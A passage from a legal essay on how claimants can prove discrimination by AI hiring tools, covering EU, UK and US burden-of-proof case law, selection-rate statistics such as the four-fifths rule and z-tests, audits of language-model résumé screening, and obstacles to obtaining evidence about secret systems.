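In *Kelly* (2011), the Court of Justice held that EU burden of proof rules do not entitle a claimant to the missing evidence. The claimant suspected sex discrimination when University College Dublin rejected him for a course, and he asked for information about the other applicants' qualifications. The Court added that refusing to disclose information could undermine the purpose of the rules, and that national courts had to prevent this.

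The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this to a job application a year later in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), according to its press release. Meister, a Russian-born engineer, answered two similar advertisements for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She believed this was because of her sex, age or ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever got the job.

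The Court of Justice held that the job applicant had no right to know even whether the company had hired someone. But a refusal to give any information could help raise a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise and had not invited her to an interview after either advertisement.

Germany's Federal Labour Court still dismissed Ms Meister's claim in 2013. On similar facts, an American court would probably have found a prima facie case under *McDonnell Douglas*, since she was qualified and the company rejected her and kept looking. The first stage is easier for American claimants, but the European rule helps a claimant more once she has raised the presumption. Ms Meister did not raise it, even though she had about as much evidence as a rejected applicant is likely to have.

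The rejected applicant should still ask the employer for its reasons and the two pass rates, and ask what the tool measures. She may get the figures she needs, and if the employer refuses entirely, she can add the refusal to her other evidence. She may also have a right to an explanation under data protection law.

### When precise figures are out of reach

The Court of Justice has been more generous to claimants who lack statistics. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, challenged an Austrian law that let universities keep part-time researchers on successive fixed-term contracts for up to eight years, but full-time researchers for only six. She argued that the law indirectly discriminated against women because more women worked part-time. She had no figures for Austrian universities, so she used figures for the whole Austrian labour market.

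In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a claimant may raise the presumption with general labour market statistics if she cannot reasonably be expected to obtain more specific ones. Sand sees this as part of a trend that has made the first stage easier for claimants when employers hold the information.

The applicant could use this judgment if she knew what the tool penalised. For example, if she learned that it marked people down for gaps in their employment, she could use national figures showing that women have more such gaps, without needing the employer's own data. If she does not know the criterion, she cannot tell which national figures are relevant.

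### The UK rule

In the UK, the rule is in section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers services, housing and education as well as work. If there are facts from which a court could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that someone broke the Act, the court must hold that they did, unless they show that they did not. A tribunal therefore has no discretion to excuse an employer that fails to prove its case.

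In *Igen v Wong* (2005), decided under earlier legislation, the Court of Appeal set out a two-stage approach for tribunals. The claimant must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which the tribunal could conclude that the employer discriminated, assuming the employer has no adequate explanation. The tribunal can draw inferences from the facts, including from evasive answers to the claimant's questions. The employer must then prove that the protected characteristic played no part whatsoever in its treatment of the claimant. Tribunals should normally expect strong evidence of this, because the employer usually has the relevant facts.

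The first stage is still an obstacle for claimants. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination was possible, and that a claimant needs something more. Unfair treatment may not be enough either. Dawson describes an English case in which a worker alleged that a manager had bullied him because of his race. The tribunal found that the manager was abrupt with all his subordinates, so the burden did not shift.

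Mr Efobi, the Royal Mail postman, argued that claimants no longer had any burden at the first stage, because section 136 says only "if there are facts", while earlier laws had referred to the claimant proving facts. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2021. It held that claimants must still prove the facts they rely on, and that Parliament had changed the wording to make clear that tribunals should consider evidence from both sides. It found that Mr Efobi had not proved enough to shift the burden.

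British courts are more helpful to a claimant who has group figures but cannot explain them. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants were less likely to pass a test they needed for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they could claim indirect discrimination without proving the reason for the disparity. So if the rejected applicant could obtain the tool's pass rates for the two groups, her claim would not fail at the first stage just because nobody could explain the tool's decisions. Without those rates, she would be in Mr Efobi's position.

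The UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, so later judgments of the Court of Justice do not bind British courts. The judgments discussed here are all older, but the UK's higher courts can now depart from the European ones.

### Could opacity alone raise the presumption?

The applicant has a respectable argument, based on *Danfoss*, that the tool's opacity is enough to shift the burden without further facts. The Court of Justice shifted the burden in that case because employees could not prove more about an opaque system. She is worse off than they were, because they had a union that could compare wages. Kogovšek Šalamon points out that job candidates and other outsiders have much less access to information than an organisation's employees. In *Danfoss*, the Court also relied on its earlier judgment against France. According to ISAP, the Court had condemned an opaque recruitment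 system in that judgment because national courts could not supervise it.

*Otero Ramos* (2017) gives the applicant some further support. A nurse in a Spanish emergency department was breastfeeding and asked her hospital to adjust her work. The hospital certified the job as free of risk, but her line manager wrote that it was not. The Court of Justice held that if she produced evidence that the hospital had not assessed her risks properly, the hospital would have to prove that it had. The applicant could argue by analogy that an employer which fails to check its tool for bias, or to tell applicants how it works, should have to prove that the tool is fair. But EU law treats the failure to assess the risks to a breastfeeding worker as sex discrimination in itself, while a failure to explain a screening tool affects men and women alike.

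The stronger reading of the EU case law is that opacity alone does not shift the burden of proof. *Danfoss* required both an opaque pay system and a gap in average pay, and the Court of Justice repeated both conditions in *Brunnhofer* (2001). The burden can also shift without opacity, as it did in *Enderby* (1993) because the British health service paid its speech therapists, who were mostly women, less than its pharmacists, who were mostly men. The pay gap therefore seems to have been the essential fact in *Danfoss*, and because the system was opaque, the women did not have to explain the gap. Kogovšek Šalamon's lecture slides contain both readings. Under one, a lack of transparency is enough to shift the burden, while the other also requires a plausible suspicion that the employer used a prohibited criterion.

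*Meister* is an even greater obstacle for claimants. The German court had asked whether an employer's refusal to disclose information raises a presumption of discrimination, and the Court of Justice answered only that it may be one factor. British law may be stricter. Under *Madarassy*, the lack of an adequate explanation becomes relevant only after the claimant has made a prima facie case, so the tool's inability to explain its results could not help establish that case.

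In principle, too, the tool's opacity is not evidence that it treated women worse, because it was as opaque to the 420 men it rejected as to her. Everyone has a sex, an age and an ethnic origin, so if opacity alone were enough, every applicant rejected by an opaque tool could make a prima facie case. A legislator might want that result to force employers to use systems they can explain, but it would be difficult to get it from the current directives, which refer to facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

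Opacity alone therefore probably does not raise the presumption, but it should reduce how much other evidence a claimant needs. In the EU, a modest difference in pass rates combined with a total refusal to explain the tool would make a good case for shifting the burden and would closely resemble *Danfoss*.

### Can the rule work for algorithms?

Some scholars think the rule fails when an algorithm makes the decision. Ljupcho Grozdanovski argued in 2021 that algorithmic discrimination seems impossible to prove, because neither side can easily get the facts it needs. He proposed a right to evidence for claimants, based on both data protection and discrimination law, and a defence for employers that could show that an algorithm had developed its bias by itself. The defence would protect an employer that could not have known about the bias, but a woman rejected because of her sex would have no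 remedy against that employer. The defence also fits poorly with EU discrimination law, which does not require intent.

Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, finds that the difficulty claimants face depends on the type of claim. In direct discrimination claims, machine learning prevents claimants from making a prima facie case, because they cannot show that a protected characteristic caused the result. In indirect discrimination claims, the problems mostly arise after the burden has shifted. Claimants won such a case in 2020, when an Italian court found that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was indirectly discriminatory.

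Parviainen (2024) reads the directives more optimistically in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, arguing that they do not require a claimant to show how an algorithm works. If a tool ranks women's CVs below comparable CVs from men, a court could infer less favourable treatment from the rankings. The burden could shift if an applicant met the advertised criteria but was rejected, and a similar test application without signs of her protected characteristic did better.

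She also suggests that an employer's breach of its legal duties to inform applicants could be enough to shift the burden, especially if the employer ignored them completely. This goes further than *Meister*. She finds support in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, under which a court would have presumed fault if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The European Commission has since withdrawn that proposal, so it is now weak evidence of what EU legislators want.

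The main objection to Parviainen's reading is that an employer that does not understand its tool may be unable to meet the burden of proving that sex played no part in a score. Parviainen replies that the employer chose the tool and can get information about it. She accepts that her approach would in effect limit employers to systems they can explain, and would restrict screening tools built on large language models. Grozdanovski is more concerned about fairness to employers, and much of the disagreement between the two is about who should bear the risk of using a system that nobody understands.

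Parviainen is less confident about test applications when a tool can give different results for the same CV. A single pair of applications would prove little, because any difference could be due to chance. But someone who submitted hundreds of matched pairs could see whether the women's versions did worse on average. The applicant could do this only if the employer was still accepting applications and had not changed the tool since rejecting her.

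## What statistics are enough to make a first case?

An applicant can make a prima facie case of disparate impact with two groups' pass rates, if the gap between them is too large to attribute to chance and the court agrees that they cover the right applicants. American courts mostly look for statistical significance, while European and British courts have no fixed threshold and judge the figures in context. In either system, the figures do little to explain why the tool rejected her, so she needs a presumption to connect the group disparity to her own rejection.

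Suppose that the employer in the invented case has handed over its figures, which few employers would do unprompted.

### The four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied. The tool's selection rate was 180 ÷ 600 = 30% for men and 80 ÷ 400 = 20% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses:

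ratio = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC has proposed to withdraw. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The tool's ratio is well below 0.8.

The EEOC (2024) kept wording in its regulations that allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged women from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants.

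The four-fifths rule was a way for agencies to decide which employers to look at first. Raghavan and Kim (2024) stress in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it has never been the legal definition of discrimination. Developers of AI tools often treat it as one. Some test a model's pass rates, remove the data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until the model passes.

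The result depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81, although its gap is 17 percentage points rather than half a point. The employer in the invented case could raise its ratio by lowering the tool's cut-off score. If 60% of men and 50% of women then passed, the gap would still be ten points, but the ratio would rise to 0.83.

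It also matters that the rule compares pass rates. The tool rejected 70% of men and 80% of women, and the ratio of those rates is 0.88, which makes the disparity seem much less serious than the pass-rate ratio of 0.67 does.

### Testing for chance

The four-fifths rule takes no account of the number of applicants. The two-proportion z-test does. It starts from the assumption that men and women had the same chance of passing, and measures how surprising the observed gap would then be:

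z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women who applied, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap, which is the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. So z is the number of standard deviations between the observed gap and zero. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, 5% of the time.

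In the invented case, 260 of 1,000 applicants passed, so p is 0.26. The standard deviation is 0.0283, and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.0283, or about 3.5. If the tool gave men and women the same chance, a gap this large would turn up about once in 2,400 rounds of hiring. The odds that the tool is biased also depend on how common biased tools are, so this result doesn't make them 2,400 to 1.

Changing the number of applicants can make the two tests disagree in either direction. The table keeps the same proportions of men and women throughout.

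| Applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | Adverse impact | 3.5 | Yes |
| 100 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | Adverse impact | 1.1 | No |
| 100,000 | 30% | 29% | 0.97 | No adverse impact | 3.4 | Yes |

Of 100 applicants, 18 of the 60 men and 8 of the 40 women passed. If four more women had passed, the gap would have closed. Even if the tool gave everyone a 30% chance, women's pass rate would fall below four-fifths of men's about a quarter of the time. An early study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule can often produce large errors, both flagging fair procedures and missing unfair ones.

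With 100,000 applicants, the z-test detects a difference of one percentage point. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data a test will find small quirks that may not justify a lawsuit. But one point here is 400 women, as many as applied in the original example. Deciding whether that matters takes human judgment, not just a formula.

The z-test is an approximation that works poorly for very small groups, so courts also accept Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from all possible outcomes.

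If an employer has too few applicants, the guidelines also say that the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or results from elsewhere if others used the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. This could help people rejected by AI tools, because developers sell the same product to many employers. Combining the results of ten employers with 100 applicants each and the same two pass rates would give a z of 3.5.

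### What American courts accept

The Supreme Court gave judges a rough standard in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors. The Court wrote that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It used the same measure a few months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, and lower courts have relied on it since. The invented case meets this standard, with a gap of 3.5 standard deviations.

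The Supreme Court has called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb, and several federal appeals courts have refused to treat it as the legal test. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a first case. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance on AI hiring tools issued under the previous administration, warned employers that meeting the rule might not protect them.

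Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would therefore have little effect on which statistics courts accept, although a lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, said in June 2026 that courts still cited them.

The First Circuit case *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) shows why the choice between statistical tests matters. Ten black claimants challenged the Boston Police Department's use of hair samples to detect drugs. Their experts thought black hair was more likely to absorb and retain contaminants, according to JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*. Almost everyone passed the drug test, and the trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the one-percentage-point gap in pass rates was too small to have practical significance.

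The appeals court reversed that ruling. It found the gap statistically significant and refused to require practical significance as well. It also explained why the four-fifths rule did not fit. In its example, reported by Courthouse News, a city with 500 black and 1,200 white officers could dismiss 90 black officers and no white ones without breaching the rule, because 82% of the black officers would remain. When nearly everyone passes, comparing failure rates is more informative. If 99% of one group and 98% of another pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.99, but members of the second group are twice as likely to lose their jobs.

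Other courts disagree about practical significance. Maatman and Riley (2014), who are lawyers for employers, noted that *Jones* set the First Circuit apart from others, notably the Tenth. A claimant in the example with 100,000 applicants would probably make a prima facie case in the First Circuit but might fail in the Tenth. The claimants in *Jones* had completed only the first step. The First Circuit sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider the city's justification and any alternatives, as it recalled when the case returned in 2016.

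### What European and British courts accept

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how large a disparity must be to make a first case. Two British women had challenged a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The figures covered the whole national workforce, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

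The Court said that a claimant could show a disparity by proving either that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men could meet the condition, or that a lesser disparity had been persistent and relatively constant over a long period. It said the 1985 figures did not appear to show the first. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 2000 that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but it found the rule justified. National courts must also ask whether the figures cover enough people and whether the pattern is only short-term or due to chance, which is roughly what the z-test measures.

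The current directives refer to a "particular disadvantage", and the Court held in *CHEZ* that this does not have to be serious or especially significant. The threshold may therefore be lower now than in *Seymour-Smith*, but nobody can express it as a ratio or a z-score. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly desirable, but they say it also leads courts in different countries to apply contradictory tests, when they use statistics at all, and lets developers choose whichever measure makes their systems look best.

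British courts consider both the size of a gap and the probability that it arose by chance. In *Essop*, the case about the Home Office's promotion test, the pass rate for minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. The probability that either gap arose by chance was 0.1%.

The rates of 30% and 20% in the invented case would probably raise the presumption of indirect discrimination in either system. In the small pool of 100 applicants, the applicant would do better to find other evidence, such as the employer's refusal to explain the tool. A gap of one percentage point would be weak initial evidence in Europe unless it recurred year after year.

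### Who belongs in the comparison

*Hazelwood* shows how much the choice of comparison pool can change the result. The federal government accused a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis of discriminating against black teachers. Over two school years the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were black. If the pool included the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of teachers in the pool were black, so the expected number of black hires was about 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. If the pool covered only the surrounding county, 5.7% were black, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

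The district argued that the city distorted the comparison by trying to keep its teaching staff half black, which might have drawn black teachers away from the suburbs. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the right pool. In *Wards Cove*, the Court rejected a comparison between cannery workers and other employees because the cannery workers were not the pool of people qualified for the other jobs.

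Figures on actual applicants avoid some of these difficulties, since everyone in the pool wanted the job. But women who expect to be rejected may not apply, and those who do may be unusually strong candidates, so equal pass rates could hide unequal treatment.

The employer might also argue that the court should count hires instead of passes, if its recruiters corrected for the tool and hired equal proportions of men and women from the original 1,000. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test had excluded black candidates disproportionately, but the state then promoted a higher proportion of black candidates than white ones. The Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" was no defence against claims by people whom the test had eliminated. The rejected applicant could rely on *Teal* because the recruiters never saw her application.

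### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard way to present the comparison. They derive it from the approach that the Court of Justice recommended in *Seymour-Smith*, which is to look at both the people who benefit from a rule and those who lose by it.

The first step is to calculate women's share of the rejected applicants and women's share of the successful ones. If the first is larger, there is a demographic disparity. In the invented case, women were 320 of the 740 people rejected (43%) and 80 of the 260 who passed (31%). The second step is to group the applicants by some relevant characteristic and repeat the calculation within each subgroup. A version in Amazon's software for testing models then averages the differences, giving larger subgroups more weight.

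Suppose that the employer divides its applicants by experience and gets these figures:

| Experience | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25% | 25% |
| Less than five years | 30 of 300 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 43% | 31% |

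The tool passed men and women with similar experience at the same rate. Women had a lower pass rate overall only because fewer of them had five years' experience.

This does not necessarily clear the employer. If the job really requires five years' experience, the fair comparison is among the 400 people who had it, and they show no disparity. If the job does not require it, the tool's preference for experience may be what the applicant is complaining about, and dividing people by experience removes the effect she needs to prove. Similarly, controlling for gaps in employment could make a tool that penalises mothers look fair.

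The choice of which characteristics to control for also affects the burden of proof. An employer normally has to justify a preference for experience at the second stage. If its expert persuades the court to control for experience at the first stage, the disparity disappears and the employer never has to prove that experience matters. Courts should therefore be wary of controlling for anything the employer has not yet justified. Wachter and colleagues leave this choice to judges. They want their measure to make the evidence consistent from case to case without automatically determining the outcome.

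### From the group to the individual

These figures are strong evidence about women as a group but weak evidence about any particular woman. If women had passed at the same 30% rate as men, 120 would have passed instead of 80. The 40 excess rejections are 12.5% of the 320 women rejected. A judge who knew nothing else about a rejected woman could therefore infer only a 12.5% chance that she would have passed if the tool had treated women like men, which is far below the balance of probabilities.

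The true figure could be higher, because 40 is a net number. An unbiased tool might have passed some different women and rejected some of the 80 who got through. But it would have passed only 120 women in total, so even if the biased tool rejected all of them, the chance that an unbiased tool would have passed a given rejected woman would be 120 out of 320, or 37.5%. If the employer had room for only 260 people, equal pass rates would have given women 104 places, 24 more than they got, and the chance would be 24 out of 320, or 7.5%. All these figures are below 50%, and they cover only the first screening, after which she might still have failed to get the job.

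Lord Leggatt considered the 80% probability in his blue bus puzzle inadequate because it was not specific to the accident. By that standard, the applicant's statistics could not prove what happened to her.

Disparate impact law avoids the problem at the first stage, where Title VII requires the plaintiff to prove that a practice causes a disparity between groups. Whether the practice cost her a job becomes important when the court decides what she should receive.

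The Supreme Court created a presumption for intentional discrimination claims in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). Eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were black, and the government supported these figures with testimony about more than 40 individual incidents. The Court held that once the government had proved a general practice of discrimination, courts should presume that the company had discriminated against each minority applicant it rejected. The company could then prove that it had a lawful reason for rejecting a particular applicant. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to narrow disparate impact, accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. Most appeals courts, however, allow this presumption only in class actions and government lawsuits, so an applicant suing alone would have to rely on *McDonnell Douglas*.

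In the UK, *Essop* places a similar burden on the employer. A claimant has to show that the test disadvantaged her group and that she failed it too. The employer can defeat her claim by showing that she failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or arriving at the wrong time.

These presumptions determine who loses when nobody can tell whether the tool's bias affected her, but they don't make it more probable that it did. Without a presumption, all 320 rejected women lose, including the 40 or more whom a fair tool would have passed. With one, they could all win unless the employer can show which of them would have failed anyway. The second result is easier to defend when the employer, unlike the applicant, has the applications and can run them again. In class actions, some American courts have compromised by calculating the pay that the group lost and dividing it among everyone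 affected. If each of the 40 missing passes had led to a job, each of the 320 women would receive an eighth of the pay for one job.

### Are algorithms easier to test than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits the human decisions for which courts developed it. They give three reasons:

- **Consistency.** An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager's judgment may vary with mood, fatigue or the order of the applications. Any disparity is therefore easier to detect.
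- **Replicability.** An expert can run the algorithm again, change one input and see what happens. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision.
- **Flatness.** A manager's decision mixes explicit criteria, unconscious bias and office culture. An algorithm is one process with inputs and an output, so the claimant can more easily identify it as the practice that caused the disparity.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class. The women challenged decisions that thousands of managers had made at their own discretion, and the Court found no common way in which the managers had used that discretion. By contrast, a federal judge provisionally allowed a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed, describing its AI recommendation system as a "unified policy".

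Their answer to the problem of opacity is convincing for the first stage of a disparate impact case. An expert can run a model on a set of applications and compare the results for men and women without understanding how the model works. They add that people's minds are opaque too, and that courts have always judged hiring practices by their results. They attribute the lack of successful lawsuits to claimants' limited information, since most people see only their own result.

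#### What résumé audits have found

An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) did this kind of testing on a large scale in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They had five commercial language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b) score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the candidates' apparent sex and race, so differences in qualifications could not explain a systematic difference in scores.

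The models gave higher scores to women than to otherwise similar men, and lower scores to black men. The researchers estimated that, for a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The pattern held across job types and subsamples. Kim and Eisler cite this study as evidence that language models produce stable differences between groups even though their answers vary.

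The study supports them on that point, but it also shows why detecting a bias may not be enough to win. A gap of one to three percentage points is likely to satisfy the four-fifths rule unless the employer is very selective. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 30% and 29%, an expert would need about 33,000 applications from each group, compared with about 300 for a gap between 30% and 20%.

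The direction of the bias would also weaken the rejected applicant's case, since these models favoured women. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the opposite in a study of three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They varied the names on more than 500 résumés and tested them against more than 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. An audit of one kind of model is therefore poor evidence about another, and the applicant needs results from the tool that rejected her.

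#### Tools that change

Kim and Eisler assume that a trained model has fixed weights, the numbers that determine its output. This is true of any one version, but a developer can replace that version at any time, and the companies behind the five models in the 2025 study have all released newer ones.

Suppose the developer in the invented case updated the tool halfway through the applications. The old version passed 90 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women, or 30% of each. The new version passed 90 of 300 men and 20 of 200 women, or 30% and 10%. The totals are still 180 and 80, and z is still 3.5, but the old version had no disparity and the new one had a ratio of 0.33. An employer could fairly object if a woman rejected by the old version relied on the combined figures. A woman rejected by the new version could make a much stronger case with that version's figures alone, if she knew the date of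 the update.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes feedback loops, in which a model's output influences its later training. A tool that learns from the employer's hiring decisions could come to favor people like those it has already let through. Rerunning today's model would then give the wrong answer about last year's applicant.

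#### Tools that each employer configures

Many employers set their own requirements and cut-off scores, so the same model might pass 30% of men and 20% of women at one company, and 60% and 50% at another. Both gaps are statistically significant with 1,000 applicants, but only the first breaches the four-fifths rule. Other employers do not use a cut-off. Raghavan and Kim point out that a recruiter may work down a ranked list until someone accepts an offer, or treat the score as one factor among several. In these cases there may be no pass rate to compare.

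The argument for pooling evidence from several employers is weaker when they configure the tool differently, because under the guidelines it matters whether they used it in the same manner. The Leadership Conference also warns that a hiring tool trained on one company's data may not work fairly in another industry or region. An expert could still run the shared model on a common set of applications and show that it ranks women lower. That would be good evidence that the developer's product disadvantages women, but each employer could argue that its own settings had a different effect.

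Flatness is a doubtful assumption here as well. One program may extract skills from a résumé, a second may score them and a person may then read the results. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that applicants cannot see which program does what. Such a process is easier to analyze step by step than a manager's thinking, but only for someone with access to every step.

#### Tools with random output

Randomness causes less trouble for group statistics than for individual scores. Even if a language model scores the same résumé differently from one run to the next, its average over thousands of résumés can be stable, as Kim and Eisler say. The z-test already allows for chance, and more runs make the result more precise.

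The problem is greater for an individual claim. Suppose an expert runs the rejected applicant's own application thousands of times. It passes 20% of the time as submitted and 30% of the time when only the name is changed to a man's. This proves that the tool treated her worse because of her sex, which a manager's testimony could hardly do. But the chance that she would have passed with a man's name on the day she applied is between 12.5% and 37.5%, by the same arithmetic as for the group.

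The burden rules then produce different results. In the United States, she could show that sex was a motivating factor, but the employer could avoid damages by proving she would probably have been rejected anyway. In the EU and the UK, the employer would have to prove that sex played no part, which the expert's results would make impossible.

All these tests require the version of the tool that rejected her, the employer's settings at the time and the applications the tool processed. An employer that has kept all three is easier to challenge than one that relied on a manager's judgment. If an employer that used the tool has kept only the refusal emails, the tool's decision is as hard to reconstruct as a manager's.

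## How can a claimant get evidence about a secret system?

An American claimant can ask a court to order the employer or developer to hand over evidence, but only after alleging enough facts to make her claim plausible. A European claimant can demand an explanation of an automated decision before she sues, even without any sign of discrimination. But that explanation concerns her own application, and she usually also needs figures about other applicants.

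### The Catch-22

In the invented case, the rejected applicant needs the two pass rates, and the employer has no reason to volunteer them. She would normally get them through discovery, in which an American court orders a party to hand over evidence (British and European lawyers call it disclosure). But she must first file a complaint with facts that plausibly suggest discrimination, and those facts are in the employer's database. If the judge lets her continue, she must explain why she needs each item she requests, which is difficult when she has never seen any of them.

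Cen and colleagues describe this circular problem as a Catch-22. They call the result "privatization of proof," in which a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that the claimant could give only if she already had that evidence.

Companies often object that the claimant does not need the evidence. They may say that a general description of their method is enough, or that the developer's own studies show that the system works. They may also say that people made the decision and the software only assisted them, as State Farm and UnitedHealth have done in lawsuits over their handling of insurance claims. Other objections are that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or expose other people's data, or that the material would be expensive to find.

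Courts can often address privacy objections by changing what the company has to produce. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* sought ChatGPT's output logs, and OpenAI objected that its users expected privacy. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs. Similarly, an employer could remove names from job applications, as long as it kept a record of each applicant's sex.

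### Substituting one kind of access for another

The applicant has none of the seven things Cen and colleagues list, but she may not need them all. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a judge does not have to choose between full disclosure and none. The table applies this idea to the invented case.

| What she lacks | Who probably has it | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
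| The model | Developer | Permission to submit test applications |
| The training data | Developer | The tool's results on a sample of real applications |
| Documentation | Developer, and partly the employer | Sworn testimony from the people who built or configured the tool |
| Logs | Employer, perhaps on the developer's servers | A count of passes and rejections by sex |
| Expertise | Developer | A neutral expert appointed by the court |
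| Computing power | Developer | Tests on the developer's machines |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software | Developer | A secure test environment, or sandbox, run by the developer |

A substitute for full disclosure can leave the claimant dependent on her opponent. OpenAI let the *New York Times* and other newspapers search its training data only in a sandbox. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results on one of the machines disappeared. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could not rely on it to trace their articles. Each side blamed the other for the loss.

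### The TrueAllele cases

The largest set of comparable rulings comes from criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses small or mixed samples of DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA results would be if the defendant had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. Defendants have asked for its source code to check whether the program does what its developer claims.

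Cen and colleagues found 24 cases with a dispute over disclosure, and courts refused to order it in 21. When deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, some state courts consider mainly whether experts generally accept a method, while others also consider whether it can be tested. State courts that also considered testability refused disclosure in all three cases, even though that standard would seem to favour it.

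In one California murder case, the defence failed to get the code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program. Prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder after DNA testing matched him to a sample from the victim's body, according to midpage's case summary, *People v. Chubbs*. TrueAllele's analysis of the match gave an extremely high likelihood ratio. The defence's DNA expert said that the result could not be fully checked without the code, according to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. The trial judge ordered disclosure, but the California Court of Appeal overturned the order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*. It held that Chubbs had not shown a particular need for the code, pointing to published studies of the program and to a defence declaration that showed the defence already understood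 the method. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, according to slides by TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics (2022).

Six years later, the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask that police found after a fatal shooting. He wanted the code for a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial. Cybergenetics would let his expert see it only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to accept automatic liability of $1 million. The court instead ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it.

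Both courts required the defendant to show a particular need. Pickett could do so largely because other courts had already forced disclosure of the code of two similar programs, and his expert had examined both. An independent review of FST, New York City's own program, found that it did not work as intended, and analysts found misleading errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. In all three cases where courts ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, the defence pointed to errors that reviewers had found in comparable software. A defendant could therefore use evidence from other cases to get around the Catch-22.

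The New Jersey judges were also unimpressed by the studies that had satisfied the court in *Chubbs*. Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and all 36 predated the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples. Different versions of a program can give very different results. Cybergenetics' slides compare nine sets of results on the Chubbs data, including two from different versions of another program, LikeLTD. Every result favoured the prosecution, but the two LikeLTD likelihood ratios differed more than a thousandfold.

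### Are civil courts more generous?

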